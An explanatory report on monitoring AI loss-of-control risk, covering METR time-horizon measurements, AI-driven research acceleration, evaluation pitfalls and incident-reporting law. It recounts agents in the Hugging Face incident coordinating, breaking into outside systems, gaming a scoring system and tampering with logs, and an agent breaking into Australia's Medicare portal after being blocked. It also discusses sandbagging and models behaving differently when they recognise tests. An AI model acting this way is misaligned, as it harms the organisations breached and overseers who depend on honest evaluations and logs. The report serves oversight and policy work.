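Evading control might also require a system to carry out a long plan without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do autonomously, measures a similar ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

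Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, breaks the calculation into three steps:

1. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task.
2. They estimate how the model's chance of success changes with the length of the task.
3. They find the length at which that chance is 50%.

The method works because the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might need only minutes for a task that takes an expert ten hours.

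In the second step, METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time the task length doubles. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A curve through those two points implies that the odds fall by about a third with each doubling.

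| Time a human expert needs | Implied chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The appropriate success rate depends on the risk. An employer deciding whether to replace staff would probably want at least 80%, which in this case means half-hour tasks. For loss of control, even a 22% chance of completing a week's work could matter, because one success might be enough.

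The UK AI Security Institute applied METR's method to cybersecurity tasks and found that the horizon doubled roughly every eight months, or faster. The institute relied on experts' estimates of how long each task would take. If the experts overestimated every time by 50%, all the horizons would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would still be correct. This makes the doubling time easier to compare across sets of tasks than the horizon.

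In May 2026, METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the estimates for the best models depended on very few tasks. If a test set has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky result could raise a model's success rate on them from 40% to 60% and move its estimated horizon from below 16 hours to well above it. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's range was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise.

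### Extrapolating a time horizon

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The new task set raised Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon from 289 to 320 minutes. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

To extrapolate, multiply the starting value by two for every doubling time that passes:

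future horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days passed ÷ doubling time).

For example, a year contains about 4.1 doublings of 89 days, and 2^4.1 is about 17, so 320 minutes becomes roughly 92 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The last column shows the effect of a full 20% reduction.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | If the starting value is 20% lower |
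|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 92 hours | 73 hours |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 29 hours |
| 196 days | 19 hours | 16 hours |

The correction matters much less than the choice of doubling time. On the fastest trend, a 20% cut delays reaching any given time horizon by about a month, while the fastest and slowest trends differ almost fivefold after a year. All the uncorrected forecasts were above 16 hours, so METR couldn't have reliably determined which one was right with the tasks it had at the time.

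The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, and companies could not keep increasing its share of their computing budgets indefinitely.

METR's next update came out on 20 November 2026 and included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures need checking against METR's own tables. If they are right, growth was still about tenfold a year.

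Extrapolating from 320 minutes to Astra's release in September gives 48, 24 and 15 hours for the three doubling times. A 40-hour week falls between the figures for the two faster trends. METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so this is only a rough check, but it counts against the slowest trend.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do every professional task that takes a person a week.

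### Companies' measures of AI research

Monitors also track how much AI speeds up AI research, because this could make dangerous abilities arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Most of the figures come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* divides them into inputs (such as the use of coding agents), the research process, and outputs (better models). The table includes figures from OpenAI, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, which notes that Anthropic's figures are unaudited.

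| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents | $2,400 a day in October 2026 at list prices | Measures use, not results |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | About eight times the earlier level | Measures quantity, not quality |
| Speed-up that models achieve on Anthropic's training-code test | From about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026 | One narrow task with a clear score |
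| Success on OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | From 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October | Task lengths are estimates |
| Success on OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours | From 13% to 35% over the same period | Task lengths are estimates |

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argued that the rise implied individual researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The size of the gain depends on how heavily research relies on code. In a simple model where research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to some power, eight times as much code doubles output if the power is one third (8^(1/3) = 2), but adds only 23% if it is one tenth.

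Researchers' own estimates are even less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff, in informal Slack polls, said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, considering it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubted even that estimate.

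OpenAI's task results are more informative because they concern real research. They also vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right about the size of the gap. A rough curve through OpenAI's two success rates for October gives a 50% horizon of just over two hours, compared with about a working week in METR's tests.

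The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon in OpenAI's work doubled roughly every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. Both horizon estimates assume that typical tasks were near the middle of their time range. Naam bases his claim of much slower growth on an 80% success rate, so his result may hold for work that needs high reliability. Monitors would benefit from tracking both success rates in real work and treating the benchmark horizon as a measure of what models can do under favourable conditions.

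### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

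Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

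The post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that benchmarks lack a scale on which each additional point means the same improvement. If so, benchmarks can still show that a new model is better than an old one, but a claim that progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on how the index spaces its points. Time horizons avoid some of this problem because hours have a meaning outside the test, although going from one hour to two may not be as hard as going from one week to two.

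METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

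This makes it easier to compare METR's figure with Anthropic's own. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). A multiplier of 1.7 is consistent with that statement. A monitor should record whether a company is comparing its research speed with last year's or with what it would be without AI, since these are different claims.

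METR still criticised the public version of the August report, saying it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey used too small a sample and overly coarse questions. These disagreements are a strong argument for outside review.

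Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate concern about publishing the evidence, but Anthropic could still show it to a government in confidence. METR takes no payment for these assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

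METR's estimate was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported earlier because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, Infobae reports. Three of these models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. This supports the warning from AISI's leaders that officials may learn late what models can do.

### How tests can mislead

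A high score shows that a model can do something when asked, but not that it would do so unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were getting better at self-replication tasks, but it had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself spontaneously. Agents did go beyond their instructions in the July attack on Hugging Face, so people monitoring these risks can't assume that models will use such abilities only when asked.

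A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. If it was, and it still failed despite researchers' best efforts to get it to complete the task, it is probably safe in that respect whatever its goals. Models can deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when researchers tell them to. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, although it accepts that its methods could have missed some cases.

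Test sets also run out of hard tasks, and then they can't measure further improvement. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete for this reason, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. Replacement tasks are expensive because someone has to find out how long experts take to do them, and a single task may take an expert weeks.

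A monitor that introduces harder tasks should run several models on both the old and the new set, to separate changes in the test from changes in the models. The figure for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes because METR revised its estimates, not because the model improved. Monitors could also use a measure without an obvious ceiling. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could show steady progress after other tests have stopped working, but perplexity alone can't show whether a model has gained a particular dangerous ability.

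Automatic scoring can make models look more useful than they are. In one study in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed a well-known programming test. Progress may also be fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models on them more easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to other work.

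Some evidence suggests that long-term progress extends beyond programming and mathematics. METR examined nine benchmarks in areas including robotics, science and self-driving cars, and found growth generally similar to the seven-month doubling in its original study. But that work predates most of the recent acceleration, so it doesn't show whether the faster pace also extends beyond those two fields.

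A model may recognise that it is being tested. In November 2026, researchers writing in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, with 36 tests of ability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The UK AI Security Institute had also seen a few cases of models noticing an evaluation and behaving differently.

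If new models get better at recognising tests, they could look safer than earlier ones even if behaviour in real use never changed. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in one out of 100 other tasks. If it recognises half of all tests, 1,000 tests will reveal about five cases of misbehaviour. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, they will reveal about one. Evaluators should therefore estimate how often a model recognises their tests, publish that estimate with the results, and compare both with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

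## Collecting reports of incidents

Monitors need incident reports to learn how often AI systems break rules in actual use, because laboratory tests can't establish this. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, though some collections also include events that could have caused harm. Incident reports can confirm or contradict what tests suggest, but they cover only events that somebody noticed and chose to report.

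### Choices in designing a reporting system

The hardest choice is what counts as an incident. As with the definitions of loss of control, a strict rule produces few reports, most of them too late to help, while a broad one may overwhelm the office with trivial cases. A compromise is to require developers to report immediately whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and to report regular totals of violations that stay inside their own networks.

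Developers are the obvious people to require reports from, because they hold the records of what their systems did. But victims sometimes notice an incident first, and employees may know about a problem their managers have missed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

A short reporting deadline lets an office respond while the event is still going on, but the first account will often be wrong. The usual solution is for the company to send a brief early notice and correct it later. If the deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident, a company that never searches its records may never have to report one.

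Reports can go to a regulator, a neutral body or the organisation whose systems the AI entered. Companies may tell a regulator less if it can fine them. The affected organisation needs to know quickly so that it can repair the weakness in its systems. Publishing the reports lets other developers learn from them and outsiders check them, but it can also expose a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. It is therefore sometimes justified to delay publication or publish only a summary.

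### Voluntary and press-based collections

The OECD's AI incidents monitor uses software to find news articles about AI and group those that describe the same event. It separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly have caused harm. The nonprofit AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one.

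Both collections cover many countries and kinds of harm, and neither depends on new legislation. However, they mostly contain what journalists found newsworthy. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal alongside a consultancy's report that contained apparently invented citations. Each is listed as one incident with five press reports, although the two have little in common. Anyone who uses the total to monitor risk should therefore first sort the entries by type and severity.

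Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It was unclear how they used the agreement in practice. The institute also found no published OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

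### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
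- people lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such deception don't count).

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been hurt or anything has been damaged.

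New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | January 2026 |
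| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's definition after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | State office for AI oversight | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice) | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
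| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Same as above | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | In effect, December 2027 at the earliest |

The public will see little of what companies report to California about AI incidents. The state's emergency office runs a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report them, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see, CalMatters (2025) reports. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

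California's rules have one advantage for monitoring loss of control, in that they cover models developers use internally. An incident report must state whether the developer was using the model internally, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 both involved internal use.

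### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were being tested on how well they could exploit software flaws, and were not supposed to have internet access. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents on 19 July. The staff connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

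OpenAI (2026) first attributed the attack to a combination of models, including one more capable than any it had released, that were fixated on solving the test. Its fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reported that agents meant to work separately had organised themselves by creating a message board, dividing up the work and passing on discoveries. They obtained limited private data and passwords from Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

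Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They spent the following days trying to get the scoring system to accept their answers, and some tried to tamper with logs.

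That effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents had read about, so most of them already had all they needed. The difficulty of the test also mattered. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A good incident report records such conditions, because another developer can check for impossible tasks in its own tests more easily than it can check for bad intentions.

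Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and looked mostly at 7–13 July, according to the statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose those dates as the scope of the incident, which leaves out late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the May activity was, so they fixed the immediate fault and let testing resume. Outsiders therefore know about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI.

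### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed breaches. According to Anadolu Agency and Reuters, Anthropic announced in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, and it reported a fourth case in September. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief Ukrainian news item from bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May and calls this the first known case of its kind. The Anthropic cases began earlier but were disclosed later, and an incident described as the first of its kind is often only the first to be disclosed.

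### Eighty-three days in the Medicare case

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in Australia as part of an internal test. The statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked some of the agent's requests for information, and the agent then broke into the portal. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident was unacceptable, though its direct effects were minor.

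In November, a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how the time was spent. The table uses the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
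| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which is correct in American time. Counting 84 days from that date to 10 September mixes time zones. Incident records should use one time zone throughout, especially when a deadline is 24 or 72 hours.

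Nearly two-thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. OpenAI discovered it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a search through records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The investigation explains why OpenAI didn't have a full report ready, but it could have sent a short warning on the first day and the details later.

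The government also lost time. OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tips and described a "security vulnerability". Staff first checked whether the weakness was real, and the news took nine days to reach the officials responsible for AI and national cybersecurity. A government that wants fast reports needs a contact point staffed at all hours and a form whose first question is whether an AI system has already entered the network.

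### What each law would have required

None of the three laws would clearly have forced OpenAI to tell Australia anything.

The breach doesn't appear to be a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around the portal's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. If it had been one, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline would have been 27 August if OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

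The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its 72-hour deadline would have expired around 15 August, but the breach would probably have fallen outside the Act's definition for the same reasons.

It is less clear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the deadline would have been 17 August. But people could reasonably disagree about whether a breach that exposed aggregate statistics is serious, and the duty may not cover an agent that OpenAI was testing internally and had not offered to anyone in Europe. The report would again have gone to a regulator elsewhere.

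The Hugging Face attack fits SB 53's deception category better, because agents tried to mislead a scoring system and tamper with logs. A lawyer could still argue that a scoring system isn't a safety control, or that the attack didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The date OpenAI discovered it is also open to dispute. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August, and OpenAI had gone public well before then. Counting from late May, when the team noticed the message board, the deadline passed in mid-June, about a month before the attack.

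The laws therefore leave two gaps. A developer whose agent breaks into an organisation doesn't have to notify that organisation, and a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make developers discover incidents sooner. A legislature could close the first gap by requiring developers to warn the victim within a day or two, whatever the damage. To address the second, it could require them to search their records regularly and report how much they searched.

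Australia may go further. Albanese's government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, though it hasn't published the review's findings. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such a rule would cover the Medicare breach without anyone having to show harm. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 but hasn't yet set the reporting deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report and acknowledged that notifying anyone is currently up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

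### Near misses and the lesson of aviation

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or a safeguard. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before entering the Medicare portal. That attempt revealed almost as much about the agent's behaviour as the successful one, but a law that requires reports only when harm occurs would not cover it. The events at OpenAI in late May were near misses too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

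American aviation learned from a crash that safety warnings need to be shared between airlines. In December 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

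The Federal Aviation Administration then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Unlike pilots' reports, AI developers' reports may reveal trade secrets, and a company may care more about its reputation than about a fine. The closest equivalent to a pilot is probably an employee, such as a member of the team that saw the message board in May. Employees could report confidentially to a body outside the company. That body could then alert other developers without naming the company.

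Australia's review also proposes protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how agencies may use information companies give them about cyberattacks. The same review suggests considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The two measures could undermine each other, because lawyers may advise a company to stay silent if its report could become evidence. Aviation handles this conflict by protecting people who quickly report honest mistakes, while still allowing punishment for concealment and recklessness.

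### Duplicates and the unit of counting

News accounts disagree on how many Australian systems the OpenAI agent "accessed". Bot Mutiny reports that The Guardian counted four, while Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* mentions three websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister said contacts with every site except the Medicare portal appeared normal and involved only public information. Depending on the counting rule, this is one incident, one incident and a near miss, or four incidents.

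The Hugging Face attack is even harder to count. It involved about 700 agents, one main victim and several accounts on other services, and it produced reports from two companies, outside investigators and dozens of newsrooms. The simplest rule is to keep one record per chain of events, with separate fields for the number of agents, the organisations affected and the reports received, so that someone who prefers to count victims can do so from the same data. Each record also needs a permanent number that later reports can cite.

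### Why a rising count is ambiguous

In the AI Incident Database, the consultancy's invented citations of August 2025 are number 1193 and the Medicare breach is number 1707. If the editors number cases in order, they added about 500 in roughly a year. This doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous, because the count depends on several things at once:

reported incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports.

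Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks in one year and cause two incidents per million tasks, of which people report 10%. That makes 200 incidents and 20 reports. The next year, agents carry out 300 million tasks, the rate halves to one incident per million and people report 20%, which makes 300 incidents and 60 reports. The number of reports triples even though each task has become safer, and total harm rises by 50% if the incidents are equally severe.

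To separate these effects, a monitor needs a denominator that measures how much opportunity there was for incidents. Aviation uses flights or hours flown. For agents, a monitor could count tasks, but an agent that edits a document for a minute has fewer chances to do damage than one that works for a week with internet access. Hours of unsupervised work, broken down by what the agent could access, would be a better measure. These hours should include tests and training, since the breaches at OpenAI happened during tests. Only the developers have these figures, so a reporting law could require them to submit the totals along with the incidents.

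To plan for the damage, a ministry needs the total number of incidents, not just the rate per hour that shows whether agents are becoming more reliable.

Reporting delays also distort the trend. The Medicare breach happened in June and became public in September, so a count of June's incidents made in July would have missed it. If half of all incidents take more than three months to become public, each new quarter will at first appear to have had about half as many incidents as it did. A monitor can avoid this false improvement by recording the dates of both the event and the report, and by comparing counts made the same length of time after each quarter ended.

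### Estimating what nobody reported

Two independent lists of incidents can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose developers report 30 breaches in a year, victims report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the victims' 40, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all breaches, the total is 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100. The two lists together contain 58 different breaches, so about 42 went unreported.

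The estimate depends on matching duplicates correctly and on the lists being independent. But a large breach is more likely to appear on both lists, and each company may learn of it from the other. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so a monitor should treat it as a minimum.

Victims will be a weak source of information about incidents if they don't know what happened to them or don't report it. Hugging Face detected its intruders itself, but the agency that runs Australia's Medicare learned about its intruders from OpenAI. Head Topics reports that, after the breach became public, the Australian Federal Police told parliament it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

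## Assessing long-run risks with registers, scenarios and forecasts

Incident reports describe past harm. To decide what to prepare for, a government also has to judge what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The UK government does this for emergencies in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. It published the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July.

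### How a register scores a risk

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score all 95 risks in the register the same way. They first describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4 and anything higher scores 5. A second score, also from 1 to 5, reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy.

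Floods suit this method well. In the 2026 register they score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Hydrologists have long records of rainfall and river levels, and a flood that happens on average once a century has about a 5% chance of happening in any five years (1 − 0.99^5). The Environment Agency can estimate how many properties are at risk, and the emergency services know from earlier floods what they will need to respond.

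A gradual loss of jobs or influence has no starting date, so it is unclear what would have to happen within five years for the scenario to count. A short window also makes persistent risks look small. An event with a constant 0.1% chance of happening each year has about a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, which scores only 2, but nearly a 5% chance within fifty years.

For unprecedented harms, officials have no past cases to show which extremes are highly unlikely, so they may exclude the outcome that worries them. The impact scale also stops at 5, the score for a severe pandemic, so an event from which society never recovered could score no higher. The choice of time window can also change the likelihood score. A 4% chance within two years scores 3, but the same yearly risk comes to almost 10% over five years and scores 4. It isn't obvious which window would apply to an AI agent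 that attacked a network without anyone intending it to.

### What Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis covers

The Cabinet Office left long-term problems out of the 2023 register to keep it usable for people who plan for emergencies. In July 2025 the government published a separate assessment of 26 such problems, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its authors considered probabilities less useful for risks that are systemic and lasting, and used three other methods:

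- They reviewed the literature and had officials and academics challenge their conclusions.
- They took possible futures from existing government scenarios, or held workshops to develop new ones.
- They mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. The map for AI, for example, links job displacement to greater inequality.

The AI chapter reaches no firm conclusion about the effect on jobs. Companies may use frontier AI to assist staff rather than replace them, but automating cognitive work could disrupt many industries and reduce income tax revenue. Repetitive roles in finance and insurance are especially exposed. In the longer term, AI could cause unemployment and a shortage of training opportunities, though it might also make some jobs accessible to less skilled people. The chapter calls monitoring employment trends crucial but does not specify what to measure. The government's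 January 2026 indicators partly fill that gap.

The AI chapter covers misuse, biased outputs, corrupted training data and an arms race, but not loss of control. The closest it comes is a warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures. The chapter on technology companies is more relevant to gradual disempowerment. It describes a future in which a few dominant firms threaten to relocate unless governments lower taxes and relax regulation.

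The analysis gives no probabilities, so a minister can't use it to decide whether AI deserves more money than antimicrobial resistance. It also describes the risks at a single point in time, and the government plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

### Where loss of control went

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Replying for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said that such scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He gave no scores and described no scenarios, so his answer doesn't show how likely the department thinks loss of control is or how it would respond. In March, Narayan (2026), replying for that department in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that many experts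 take the possibility of loss of control seriously.

The 2026 guide classifies AI as a chronic risk and refers readers to the Chronic Risks Analysis. It does not list AI separately among the most significant risks. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks affect it. For example, AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, so it can raise the score of a cyberattack even though AI has no score of its own. Defence Online (2026) reports that the new edition added seven risks, and the guide names a broad failure of digital systems as one of them.

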